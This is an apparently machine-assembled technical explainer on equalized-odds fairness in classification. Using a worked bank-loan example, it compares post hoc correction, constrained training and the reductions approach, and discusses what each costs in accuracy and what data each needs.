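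Changing the loss doesn't help when the model class is limited. A model that told the two kinds of women apart would have a lower squared loss, but a one-feature model that uses A can't do this. The theorem assumes that training can reach the true probabilities, and Woodworth and colleagues point out that no method can learn these from finite data for every population. For this reason, they found the theorem "very unsatisfying" as a practical guide.

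Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, are more optimistic. They argue that developers can now approximate the optimal scores well because they can train large models, and they cite experiments on real data in which correction did well. They also cite a proof that the scores need only be multicalibrated, which is a weaker condition than optimality. A model with millions of weights is less likely than a one-feature model to drop a useful payment record. But a model's size doesn't prove that it has kept the differences within each group, and the example with a weight allowance of 0.3 shows that overall loss is a poor way to check.

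### Changing the decisions that cost least

More recent work describes what the best correction looks like once the probabilities are known. For some fairness requirements, it is an ordinary threshold rule with a shifted threshold. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the form

approve if P(Y = 1 | x, a) ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2)·w(x, a)

where w depends on the fairness requirement and λ on how strictly the bank enforces it. With λ = 0, the threshold is the usual one half. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the thresholds for approximate equalized odds, in which the groups' error rates may differ by a small amount. When there are several protected attributes, as in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the threshold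 varies from person to person according to the probability that the person belongs to each group.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the optimal correction in terms of which labels to flip. They start from the most accurate classifier and calculate two quantities for each applicant. The first is the expected accuracy the bank loses by flipping the label, which equals the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. This is 0.692 − 0.308, or about 0.385, for a woman with a flawed record and 0.946 for a woman with a clean record. The second is how much the flip changes the gap between the groups' error rates. Dividing the change in the gap by the lost accuracy gives a "bias score", which measures how much fairness the bank gains relative to the accuracy it loses.

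Equalized odds involves two gaps, so each applicant has two bias scores: s₀ for the gap in false positive rates and s₁ for the gap in true positive rates. Chen and colleagues proved that an optimal rule flips a label when z₀s₀ + z₁s₁ is greater than 1, for two numbers z₀ and z₁ that the bank has to find. In the running example, setting both to −0.1 works:

| | Accuracy lost per flip | s₀ | s₁ | −0.1·s₀ − 0.1·s₁ | Flip? |
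|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record | 0.946 | −0.57 | −2.29 | 0.29 | No |
| Women, flawed record | 0.385 | −16 | −4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Men, clean record | 0.385 | −4 | −16 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Men, flawed record | 0.946 | −2.29 | −0.57 | 0.29 | No |

The scores are negative because they measure men's rates minus women's, and "predict A" favors women. The rule rejects the 130 women with flawed records and approves the 130 men with clean ones. These 260 flips cost 0.385 correct decisions each, or 100 in total, which takes the bank from 900 correct decisions to 800. It is "predict X" again. (The proof assumes that bias scores vary continuously, which they don't in a population with four kinds of applicant, but here the rule works anyway.)

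Demographic parity gives each decision a single bias score, so the bank can rank its decisions by that score and flip them in order until the gap is small enough. Equalized odds allows no such ranking. When Chen and colleagues tightened the permitted gap from 0.15 to 0.01 on artificial data, the optimal rule restored some labels it had flipped under the looser limit.

Their method also doesn't require the bank to know an applicant's sex when it decides. Instead, the bank trains an auxiliary model to estimate the probability of each combination of sex and outcome from the applicant's features. In six tasks on photographs of faces, the method at its strictest setting was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than Hardt and colleagues' correction.

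But the auxiliary model reads the features again, unlike a correction that sees only the base model's output and A. A bank with a good auxiliary model could recover "predict X" even if its vendor supplied only the labels of "predict A", because the auxiliary model would supply the payment record. The bank would also have to collect the features, train a second model on them and run it on every applicant, so an organization that chose post hoc correction to avoid this work gains little.

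Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, has a similar structure and also handles outcomes with more than two classes. For each possible label, it adds a fairness penalty to the estimated risk of error, and it chooses the label with the lowest total. The penalty depends on the estimated probability that the person belongs to each group. For equalized odds, these groups are combinations of sex and outcome, such as women who would repay, so a poor estimate of repayment can distort both the estimated risk and the penalty.

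Both teams analyzed how errors in the estimated probabilities affect the corrected model. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall in accuracy grows at most with the square root of the average error, plus a term that shrinks as the validation sample grows. The amount by which the model exceeds the permitted gap depends only on the size of that sample, because the bank tunes the rule on people whose sex and outcome it knows. Poor estimates therefore harm accuracy more than fairness. Xian and Zhao found that accuracy is most sensitive to bad estimates when the permitted gap is small, which they offer as one reason the accuracy of corrected models often falls steeply as the fairness requirement approaches exact equality.

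### Do the standard toolkits use labels or scores?

Whether a correction tool uses the probability scores depends on the tool and, for Fairlearn, on the version. According to Fairlearn's current documentation, its correction tool, ThresholdOptimizer, defaults to a classifier's probabilities if the classifier provides them, then to its raw decision values, and to hard labels only if neither is available. This has been the default since version 0.10. Before that, the tool used the output of the model's "predict" function, which for a classifier means hard labels, unless the user chose otherwise. Before version 0.7, users did not have that choice.

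AIF360's documentation describes separate tools for labels and scores. EqOddsPostprocessing, the hard-label linear program, takes true and predicted labels. CalibratedEqOddsPostprocessing takes scores and aims to keep them calibrated. Despite its name, it doesn't impose both conditions of equalized odds. The user must choose one quantity to equalize: a false positive rate adapted to scores, the corresponding false negative rate, or a weighted combination of the two.

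The bank with 1,000 applicants can reach 80% accuracy if it trains a model that outputs the four optimal probabilities and passes them to Fairlearn's current default, which can apply separate thresholds. If it first converts the probabilities to labels at 0.5 and gives those to AIF360's linear program, that conversion discards the information from the payment record, and no setting of the program can exceed 50% accuracy.

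## How much of the accuracy loss is avoidable?

The drop from 90% to 50% among the bank's 1,000 applicants is an extreme case, and 30 of those 40 percentage points were avoidable. Most corrections reduce accuracy by less. The size of the drop depends only on the base model's error rates and the make-up of the population, but how much of it is avoidable also depends on the features, which the correction does not use.

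### The worst-served group sets the ceiling

Let a model's "signal" in a group be its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A perfect model has a signal of 1, and a model that approves repayers and defaulters equally often has a signal of 0. With hard labels, subtracting the two equations for the corrected rates gives

new signal = (T − F)·(p₁ − p₀)

Both p₁ and p₀ are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Correction can therefore shrink or reverse a group's signal but can't strengthen it. Equalized odds gives every group the same rates and therefore the same signal, which can't be stronger than the weakest group's signal before correction.

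This is why correction leaves only constant predictors if even one group has a signal of 0, as happened when the bank approved every woman and judged men by their payment record. It happens even if that group is tiny and the original predictions for everyone else are excellent. A bank that compares combinations of sex and race has more groups than one that compares only men and women, and any of them can reduce the corrected model's accuracy for the others.

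When outcomes are balanced, the corrected model's accuracy is one half plus half its signal. Suppose there are 500 men and 500 women, half of each group repays, and the base model's (FPR, TPR) is (0.1, 0.9) for men and (0.4, 0.6) for women. The signals are 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected model can't be more than 60% accurate. It reaches 60% by leaving the women at (0.4, 0.6) and bringing the men there too. To do this, the bank reverses a random 37.5% of its decisions about men:

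0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6

Accuracy for men falls from 90% to 60%. Of the 188 or so decisions that change, about 169 had been right. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, but the size of that drop depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With 900 men and 100 women, overall accuracy would fall from 87% to 60%.

The correction can also reduce accuracy for both groups. Suppose the model is lenient with women, at (0.4, 0.9), and strict with men, at (0.1, 0.6). Its accuracy is 75% and its signal is 0.5 for each group. The best common point is about (0.31, 0.69), where accuracy is 69.2% for everyone. To reach that point, the bank rejects a random 23% of the women it had approved and approves a random 23% of the men it had rejected. The 75% ceiling can't be reached here because the model makes different kinds of mistakes about men and women.

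### A limit on the cost of correction

Woodworth and colleagues proved that correcting an α-discriminatory model for equalized odds raises its error rate by at most α. To prove this (their Lemma 4), they use the higher of the two groups' false positive rates and the lower of their true positive rates as the target for both groups.

Suppose first that the target is on or above the diagonal. It is no further left and no higher than either group's own point, so it lies in the triangle between that point and the two ends of the diagonal, and both groups can reach it. Moving there raises each group's false positive rate by at most α and lowers its true positive rate by at most α. The error rate therefore rises by at most α among both defaulters and repayers, and so by at most α overall. The best correction is at least as accurate as this one, so it also loses at most α in accuracy.

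If the target is below the diagonal, some constant predictor has a lower false positive rate and a higher true positive rate than the target, so the limit still holds. (Woodworth and colleagues assume that every group's true positive rate is at least one half and its false positive rate at most one half. This second case makes the assumption unnecessary.)

In the example where accuracy for men falls from 90% to 60%, α is 0.3, so the lemma limits the loss in overall accuracy to 30 points. The actual loss is 15 points when the groups are the same size and 27 points with 900 men and 100 women. It approaches 30 as the share of women shrinks toward zero, so no smaller multiple of α would be a valid limit in every case.

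For "predict A", α is 1, so the lemma guarantees only that the corrected model's error rate is at most 110%. With balanced outcomes, a constant predictor satisfies equalized odds and is wrong half the time, so the lemma is useful only if the base model's error rate plus α is below 50%. That means α must be below 0.4 for a model with 90% accuracy.

### Why equal opportunity usually costs less

The bank loses less accuracy under equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In the same example, with 500 men at (0.1, 0.9) and 500 women at (0.4, 0.6), the bank can leave its decisions about men alone and approve 75% of the women it had rejected. Women's true positive rate then rises to 0.9, the same as men's. Overall accuracy is 71.25%, compared with 60% under equalized odds. But women's false positive rate rises to 0.85, so the bank now lends to most of the women who will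 default.

The American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied show a similar difference, measured in profit. The lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. The scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups, and the lender can't use that extra accuracy under equalized odds.

The missing 19.8% is the profit lost by imposing equalized odds on this particular score, and shouldn't be read as the loss from equalized odds in general. The formula behind the score is proprietary, and Hardt and colleagues worked only with the scores. A fair model trained on the underlying credit files might have kept more of the profit, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

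### Objections to random flipping

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues raise two objections to a method related to equalized-odds correction, which equalizes one kind of error across groups while keeping scores calibrated. The method replaces a random share of the better-served group's scores with that group's average. This makes predictions strictly worse for that group, and chance decides which of its members are affected. They also proved that, if the original classifiers can't be improved, no other method that meets both requirements makes fewer errors. Their objections therefore apply to the combination of requirements as much as to the randomization. For predicting reoffending, they recommend better data or features for the group with the worse predictions.

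Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined how randomization affects individual borrowers in the credit data. In their example, the correction gives a white applicant with a credit score of 25, on a scale of 0 to 100, a 50% chance of a loan. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 gets the same chance, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. One with a score of 24.5 gets no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. Some black applicants get a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant gets, and no black applicant gets a 50% chance.

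Their remedy is to let the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score between the two thresholds. The applicant who scores 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to be approved as the applicant who scores 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy hardly changes, and the largest gain is 0.016 percentage points. Smoothing therefore distributes the burden more sensibly within a group but doesn't reduce it. It also requires a score, because with only hard labels the bank can't tell which of the men it approved came closest to being rejected.

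Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, point out that a lottery is sometimes the only fair way to allocate something scarce and indivisible, such as one job between two identical candidates. But that doesn't justify a lottery among applicants whom a bank treats as identical only because its base model discarded the payment record.

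### How a rare outcome hides a collapse

When outcomes are unbalanced, accuracy is a poor measure of how much a correction has harmed a model. If 10% of people are positives, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

Suppose a hospital screens 500 women and 500 men for a disease that 70 of the women and 30 of the men have. Its model flags 56 of the 70 ill women, along with 43 healthy ones, and never flags a man. It is right about 443 women and 470 men, or 91.3% of patients. Its signal for men is 0, so correction leaves only constant predictors, and the most accurate of these flags no one. Accuracy falls by 1.3 points, to 90%, and the model no longer flags any of the 56 ill women it flagged before.

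*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a formula that helps to detect such cases. If a model satisfies equalized odds, the share of a group that it labels positive is

FPR + (share of real positives in the group) × (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting one group's share of positive labels from the other's removes the first term. So if the groups differ in their share of real positives, the size of the signal is the difference in their shares of positive labels divided by the difference in their shares of real positives. When repayment rates differ by 80 points, "Predict X" approves 74% of women and 26% of men, a difference of 48 points, so its signal is 48/80, or 0.6.

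In the hospital, 14% of women and 6% of men are ill, but the corrected model flags no one in either group, so its signal is 0. Any model that satisfies equalized odds and labels two groups positive at the same rate, although their real rates differ, has collapsed to a constant predictor. Such a model also satisfies demographic parity, so someone who checked only the approval rates might think it unusually fair.

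### When no fair model beats a constant one

Even the best training method can't always avoid the accuracy loss. Pinzón and colleagues proved that for some populations, no predictor, even a randomized one, satisfies equal opportunity and is more accurate than the best constant predictor. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so the result applies to it too.

One of their examples has four kinds of people. Here it is as a population of 800 loan applicants:

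| | Applicants | Repay | Default | Change in correct decisions if the bank rejects them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, flawed record | 300 | 135 | 165 | +30 |
| Men, clean record | 100 | 75 | 25 | −50 |
| Women, flawed record | 200 | 150 | 50 | −100 |
| Women, clean record | 200 | 160 | 40 | −120 |

The best constant predictor approves everyone and is correct for the 520 who repay, an accuracy of 65%. The only change that raises accuracy is to reject the men with flawed records, who are slightly more likely to default than to repay. That gives 550 correct decisions, or 68.75%, the highest accuracy possible without a fairness requirement.

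But rejecting these men also rejects 135 of the 210 men who would repay, so equal opportunity requires the bank to reject the same proportion of the 310 women who would repay. Lowering the men's true positive rate by one percentage point adds about 0.5 correct decisions, but lowering the women's by the same amount removes at least 2.1, because every woman is more likely to repay than to default. Each step away from approving everyone therefore reduces accuracy. If the bank rejected all the men with flawed records and lowered the women's true positive rate to match the men's with as few errors as possible, its accuracy would be 51.6%.

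The loss here is less than four points, but it can be larger. In a population that Pinzón and colleagues generated at random, 77% of people belong to one group, and 89% of that group are positives. The best unconstrained predictor is right 86.5% of the time. Under equal opportunity, no predictor does better than the best constant one, which is right 80.6% of the time, so the loss is 5.9 points.

This conflict can't occur if the features determine the outcome, because a perfect predictor then exists and is fair. When outcomes are uncertain, Pinzón and colleagues show that some predictor satisfies equal opportunity and is more accurate than every constant one if each group contains both people who are more likely than not to have a positive outcome and people who are less likely than not to have one. For example, if approving everyone is the best constant policy, the bank can improve accuracy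 in both groups by rejecting a few of the unlikely repayers in each, in proportions that lower both true positive rates equally. The 800 applicants don't meet the condition because women with any given features are at least as likely to repay as to default.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If only 30 of the 300 men with flawed records repaid, instead of 135, each point would add 8.4 correct decisions among men and still remove only 2.1 among women.

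Pinzón and colleagues write that their results can also be used for equalized odds. That is true of the impossibility but not of this condition. Suppose that 100 women and 900 men apply:

| | Applicants | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Women, flawed record | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Men, clean record | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Men, flawed record | 800 | 80 | 720 |

Both groups contain likely and unlikely repayers, and a rule that satisfies equal opportunity can reach an accuracy of 82.75%, compared with 77.6% for rejecting everyone. Under equalized odds, no rule is more accurate than rejecting everyone. The records are such weak evidence of which women will repay that the women's true positive rate can't be more than about 1.5 times their false positive rate, and equalized odds requires the same rates for men. Since 776 of the 1,000 applicants default, approving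 people at those rates would add more bad loans than good ones. If equal numbers of applicants repaid and defaulted, some rule satisfying equalized odds would be more accurate than rejecting everyone as long as the probability of repayment varied within each group.

### Compare the corrected model with the best fair model

You can't tell from the base model's error rates whether a loss was avoidable. Suppose two banks each have the applicants from the earlier example, 500 men and 500 women, half of whom repay. At each bank, an applicant's payment record predicts repayment correctly for 90% of men and 60% of women. Nothing else in the first bank's files helps predict repayment.

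The second bank also has a rental history, which is right 74% of the time for both sexes and whose errors are unrelated to those of the payment record. The bank's models can use only one feature, and training selects the payment record because it is right 75% of the time overall.

Both banks have the same base model, the same error rates and the same corrected model, which is 60% accurate. At the first bank, no fair rule can do better, because nothing in its files predicts women's repayment more accurately. At the second bank, a model that used the rental history would have been fair and 74% accurate. The avoidable loss is therefore the difference in accuracy between the corrected model and the best fair model. The rest of the loss, from the base model to the best fair model, is due to the fairness requirement itself.

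| | Base model | Best fair model | Corrected model | Price of the requirement | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants, "predict A" | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Bank with only the payment record | 75% | 60% | 60% | 15 points | 0 |
| Bank with the rental history too | 75% | 74% | 60% | 1 point | 14 points |
| 800 applicants, equal opportunity | 68.75% | 65% | 65% | 3.75 points | 0 |

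Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) make the same separation in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, calling the part that the data impose aleatoric and the part that comes from the developer's choices epistemic. To estimate the best fair accuracy, they search over the probabilities of predicting each label for each combination of group and true outcome, allowing only probabilities that some classifier could produce from the available features. Without that restriction, the estimate would be close to 100%, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. Their algorithm adds the restriction in steps, so apart from sampling error its estimate can be too high but not too low.

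"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable with the data at hand. When Wang and colleagues erased 50% or 70% of one group's feature values and 10% of the other's, the estimated limit on accuracy fell. Collecting the missing data can make up for such gaps, which no training method can do.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* offers a simpler estimate for equal opportunity and demographic parity, though not for equalized odds. It needs only each person's group and probability of being a positive. The procedure sets the groups' thresholds on one part of the sample and measures the resulting error and remaining unfairness on the other. It then adjusts the thresholds until the unfairness is as small as required.

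The estimate of the best fair accuracy can be wrong if the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong. If the bank used the earlier score of 0.9 for every woman and 0.1 for every man, the best fair accuracy would appear to be 50%, and the collapsed model would look optimal. For one set of photographs, the researchers got the probabilities without a model, by averaging the labels that several people had given each image.

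A bank can also look for avoidable loss without estimating the limit, by training a fair model on all of its features. If that model is more accurate than the corrected one on new applicants, the bank could have avoided losing at least the difference in accuracy. If it isn't, some of the loss may still be avoidable, because a better fair model may exist.

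## How is fairness built into training, and what does that cost?

Constrained training searches for the most accurate model among those whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a set limit. For the bank's 1,000 applicants, it selects "predict X", the most accurate fair rule.

A rule without coin tosses can treat each sex in four ways: approve everyone, reject everyone, follow the payment record or reverse it. That makes 16 rules for the two sexes, and only three are more accurate than "predict X". One is "predict A", another approves every woman and follows the payment record for men, and the last follows the payment record for women and rejects every man. Each of these three has at least one error rate that differs between the sexes by 80 points or more, so even a loose limit excludes them all, as long as it is below 80 points.

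Tang and Zhang proved a general version of this advantage. With the same loss and the same fairness requirement, a model trained under the constraint does at least as well as one corrected afterwards. Any correction computed from the base label and A is also a function of X and A, so a search over all such functions, including randomized ones, covers it. But a real bank can't run that search, because it has only a sample of past applicants and a limited hypothesis class.

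### Train under a limit, then correct what remains

Requiring exactly equal rates on a sample is too strict. If the sample contains two men and three women who repaid, the men's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the women's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rates match only if the model approves all five or none of them. Even rates that match exactly on the sample almost never match exactly in the population.

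Woodworth and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure that tolerates small gaps. The bank splits its past cases into two halves and takes two steps:

1. On the first half, find the model in the hypothesis class that makes the fewest mistakes, among those whose true and false positive rates each differ between groups by less than a small limit.
2. On the second half, apply post hoc correction to that model, again allowing a small gap.

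So they kept post hoc correction as a second step, although their own example shows how badly it can fail. It is safe there because the first step has already made the model nearly fair, and correcting an α-discriminatory model lowers its accuracy by at most α. In the running example, the first step selects "predict X", which needs almost no correction.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the result. Let n be the number of past cases and P the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the running example P is 5%, the share of men who repay and also of women who default. Let V be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of people whom its models can label in every possible way. If the class contains a fair model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

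error ≤ error of the best fair model in the class + C₁·√((V + log(1/δ)) / (n·P))

discrimination ≤ C₂·√(log(1/δ) / (n·P))

Here "discrimination" is the smallest α for which the final model is α-discriminatory, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. To come within e of the best fair error and keep discrimination below α, the bank needs on the order of (V/e² + 1/α²)/P cases.

V appears only in the first bound, so a richer hypothesis class requires more data for accuracy but not for fairness. This holds only because of the second step.

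### What goes wrong without the second step

Theorem 2 shows that after the first step alone, discrimination can grow with the size of the hypothesis class. The proof uses a class in which one model is exactly fair and makes a few mistakes about everyone. Every other model makes mistakes only on the rarest combination of group and outcome.

Suppose the bank has many candidate features, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of the men who repay and makes no other mistakes. The first half of its data contains 50 men who repaid. The chance that a given feature classifies all of them correctly is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the features' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one feature does this is 5% with ten features and 99.4% with 1,000. A model that uses such a feature has no errors, and therefore no gap, on that half of the data, so training picks it and the bank ends up with a true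 gap of 10 points.

For a class of N models, Theorem 2 puts the discrimination after the first step, with probability at least one half, at no less than

(3/4)·log((N − 1)/5) / (n·P)

This shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the corresponding upper bound in the same paper shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. Both results show that complexity matters, but they don't settle how quickly the problem shrinks with more data.

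The bank can detect the lucky feature using the second half of the data. It now checks one model instead of 1,000, and the chance that the model makes no mistake on 50 new men who repaid is only 0.5%. The correction can fit little noise, because it only mixes the 16 possible rules that map a base label and a sex to a decision, however rich the original model class was. The bank can also repeat the correction as new cases arrive, without retraining the model.

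### Small groups set the sample size

Both bounds depend on n·P, the expected number of cases in the rarest combination. Among 1,000 past applicants, the bank has 450 women who repaid but only 50 men who did. If it measures a true positive rate of 80% for each group, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points for women and 5.7 for men. Adding more women to the sample would therefore tell the bank little about whether it treats men fairly.

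Worst-case guarantees require much more data. Woodworth and colleagues analyzed a simple test that measures the gap on a sample and compares it with a cutoff. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 5% of the population, then by their formula about 207,000 applicants are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a fair model from one with a 10-point gap. If all four combinations were equally common, about 41,000 would be enough. These figures are conservative, but any test would need more data as the rarest combination became rarer. Woodworth and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives developers a reason to collect data on minorities they might otherwise neglect.

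### Why the constrained problem can be hard to solve

The first step is to find the model with the fewest mistakes, which is already hard for linear models without any fairness requirement. Developers usually avoid this difficulty by minimizing a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, which standard algorithms can do quickly. Theorem 3 shows that this approach can fail once training includes equalized odds.

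The theorem is about finding a model whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of the best fair linear model's and whose yes-or-no labels are at most 1/8-discriminatory. The model may be random and need not be linear. Under the standard assumption that certain logic problems (refuting random K-XOR formulas) are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a model for every population.

The proof starts from a problem that Amit Daniely showed is hard under the same assumption. Some linear rule is right about more than 90% of a population, and the task is to find any rule that does noticeably better than guessing. Woodworth and colleagues make this population a minority that is one sixteenth of a larger one. The majority contains only two kinds of people, and a single feature tells them apart. Predicting from that feature gives the majority exactly the error rates that the unknown linear rule would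 give the minority.

Without a fairness requirement, a learner could do well on the majority and ignore the minority. Under equalized odds, low error rates for the majority require similarly low ones for the minority. The fair model must then misclassify at most about 46% of the minority, which is accurate enough to solve a problem that presumably has no fast algorithm. A fast algorithm for fair learning would therefore also solve that problem quickly.

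This result concerns the worst case, and a lender's data may be much easier. But it means that every practical method has to settle for an approximate search or weaken the fairness requirement.

### Putting a price on unfairness

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns training under a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training runs. The method assigns a penalty to each violation of equalized odds, trains a model to minimize mistakes plus penalties, then adjusts the penalties and trains again.

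For each sex and each outcome, the method compares the share of applicants whom the model approves with the share it approves among everyone with that outcome. The difference may be at most c in either direction. Two sexes, two outcomes and two directions make eight constraints, and each has a price λₖ, known in optimization as a Lagrange multiplier. The total to minimize is

error + the sum over k of λₖ·(violationₖ − c)

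Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. One player, the learner, chooses a model to make the total small, and the other chooses prices to make it large, with the sum of the prices limited to some number B. Each round has three parts:

1. Set each price to B·exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), where θₖ is a running record of how badly past models have violated constraint k. It starts at zero.
2. Train a model that minimizes the total at these prices.
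3. Measure the model's violations on the training data, and add η·(violationₖ − c) to each θₖ, where η is a learning rate.

The rounds stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its average choice. The output is the whole collection of models. To decide on an applicant, the bank draws one at random and applies it.

The second part is ordinary training because the prices translate into weights on individual applicants. Let λ(a, y) be the price for approving too many people of sex a with outcome y, minus the price for approving too few. Approving one such person then adds

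λ(a, y)/P(a, y) − (λ(women, y) + λ(men, y))/P(y)

to the usual cost of a mistake. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can handle this, and it doesn't need to know anything about fairness.

In the running example, all prices start out equal and cancel, so the first model is "predict A". Its worst violations are approving too few of the men who would repay and too many of the women who would default. Suppose each of these violations has a price of 0.1 and all other prices are zero. For a man who would repay, the formula gives −0.1/0.05 + 0.1/0.5 = −1.8, so wrongly rejecting him now costs 2.8 instead of 1. Wrongly approving a woman who would default also costs 2.8. Mistakes about women who would repay and men who would default cost 0.8 each.

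| | Cost of approving them all | Cost of rejecting them all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record | 10 × 2.8 = 28 | 360 × 0.8 = 288 | Approve |
| Women, flawed record | 40 × 2.8 = 112 | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | Reject |
| Men, clean record | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 40 × 2.8 = 112 | Approve |
| Men, flawed record | 360 × 0.8 = 288 | 10 × 2.8 = 28 | Reject |

Training selects "predict X" when the penalty weight is between 1/18 and 7/18. At a lower weight it still selects "predict A", and at a higher one it overshoots and approves every man and no women.

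The penalties also work when the model may use only one feature, a case in which even training with the squared loss discarded the payment record. At a penalty of 0.1, predicting from sex makes 100 mistakes that count as 2.8 each, for a total of 280. Predicting from the payment record makes 200 mistakes, but 180 of them count as only 0.8 each and the other 20 as 2.8, for a lower total of 200.

### Why the output is a mixture of models

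For some populations, a model can't be both fair and useful without randomness. In the earlier example of a bank with 500 men and 500 women, the payment record predicts correctly for 90% of the men and 60% of the women, and no other information helps. Without randomness, a rule can give both sexes the same error rates only if it makes the same decision for everyone. Tang and Zhang showed that, in general, deterministic models can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions.

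At this bank, constrained training over deterministic rules would return a constant predictor with 50% accuracy, while correcting the base model gives 60%. The two-step procedure has the same weakness if its first limit is below 30 points, because Theorem 1 compares the result only with the best fair model in the hypothesis class. Choosing at random between two rules restores the accuracy to 60%. The bank follows the payment record for everyone with probability 62.5%, and otherwise follows it for women and reverses it for men.

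A bank that wants a single model can instead try a grid of fairness penalties, train one model at each setting and choose the one it likes best. For two groups, the grid for equalized odds has only two dimensions. For four groups it would need six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider infeasible.

Their guarantees resemble those of Woodworth and colleagues. For most hypothesis classes, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The remaining gap for each sex and outcome shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases in that group. If 50 men and 450 women repaid, the bound for those men is three times as large as the bound for those women. The method doesn't correct the model on fresh data, so its fairness on new applicants also depends on the complexity of the hypothesis class.

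The number of rounds needed for the guarantee is impractically large. If the penalty weights can add up to at most 100, which leaves an extra gap of about one percentage point, and ν is 0.01, the bound for two groups is about 3.5 billion rounds. Developers use far fewer. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020), for example, used 50.

Theorem 3 also limits this method. Its guarantees assume that each training run finds the model with the lowest weighted cost, which is a hard problem for linear models. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimize smoother losses. These usually work well but don't strictly satisfy the assumption.

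Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have analyzed many algorithms for the constrained training of neural networks, but none is widely accepted as standard. They built a benchmark from US Census data and used it to compare three recent algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

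### A weaker requirement that makes correction free

Woodworth and colleagues also tried relaxing the requirement. A score R satisfies equalized correlations if

cov(R, A)·var(Y) = cov(R, Y)·cov(Y, A)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. The condition allows the score to be correlated with sex, but only as much as follows from the correlation of each with repayment.

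For a linear model, this condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so it is generally easy to find the best model that satisfies it under a convex loss. If X, A and Y are jointly normal, the condition is equivalent to equalized odds for linear models, and the best fair model under the squared loss is linear (Theorem 4).

For other data, equalized correlations is weaker than equalized odds. In the running example, a yes-or-no model satisfies it whenever the gaps for repayers and for defaulters cancel. The bank could approve 90% of the women and 70% of the men who would repay, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men who would default. Women's 20-point lead among repayers cancels their 20-point deficit among defaulters, so equalized correlations holds even though both error rates differ between women and men.

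In return, correction no longer costs anything. Theorem 5 states that the best linear model satisfying equalized correlations, under the squared loss, can be derived from the best unconstrained linear model R̂ without access to X. With all variables shifted to have a mean of zero, it is

R* = R̂ − α·(A − R̂·cov(Y, A)/var(Y))

Here α is a coefficient that the bank can calculate from the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. It is unrelated to the α in "α-discriminatory".

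In the running example, the unconstrained model has a weight of about 0.28 on the payment record and 0.67 on sex. The ratio cov(Y, A)/var(Y) is 0.8 and α is about 1.42. The correction multiplies the score by 1 + 0.8 × 1.42, or about 2.14, and subtracts 1.42·A. The weight on the record becomes 0.28 × 2.14 = 0.6, and the weight on sex becomes 0.67 × 2.14 − 1.42 = 0. After undoing the shift, the corrected model is 0.6·X + 0.2, the fair model that uses only the payment record. The score for a man with a clean record rises from 0.308 to 0.8, and the score for a woman with a flawed record falls from 0.692 to 0.2.

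This works because the payment record still has some weight in R̂, and the correction only has to rescale that weight. The theorem requires the best linear model with no limit on its weights. If a limit had reduced the record's weight to zero, as in the earlier example with an allowance of 0.3, no multiple of the score would include the record.

### Does the bank need to know an applicant's sex?

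All of these methods need data on sex during training or setup. They differ in whether the bank must also know the sex of each new applicant.

| | Retrains the model? | Needs sex at the time of decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc correction | No | Yes |
| Two-step procedure | Yes | Yes, for the second step |
| Reductions approach | Yes, in every round | Only if sex is one of the features |
| Correcting a linear model for equalized correlations | No | Yes |

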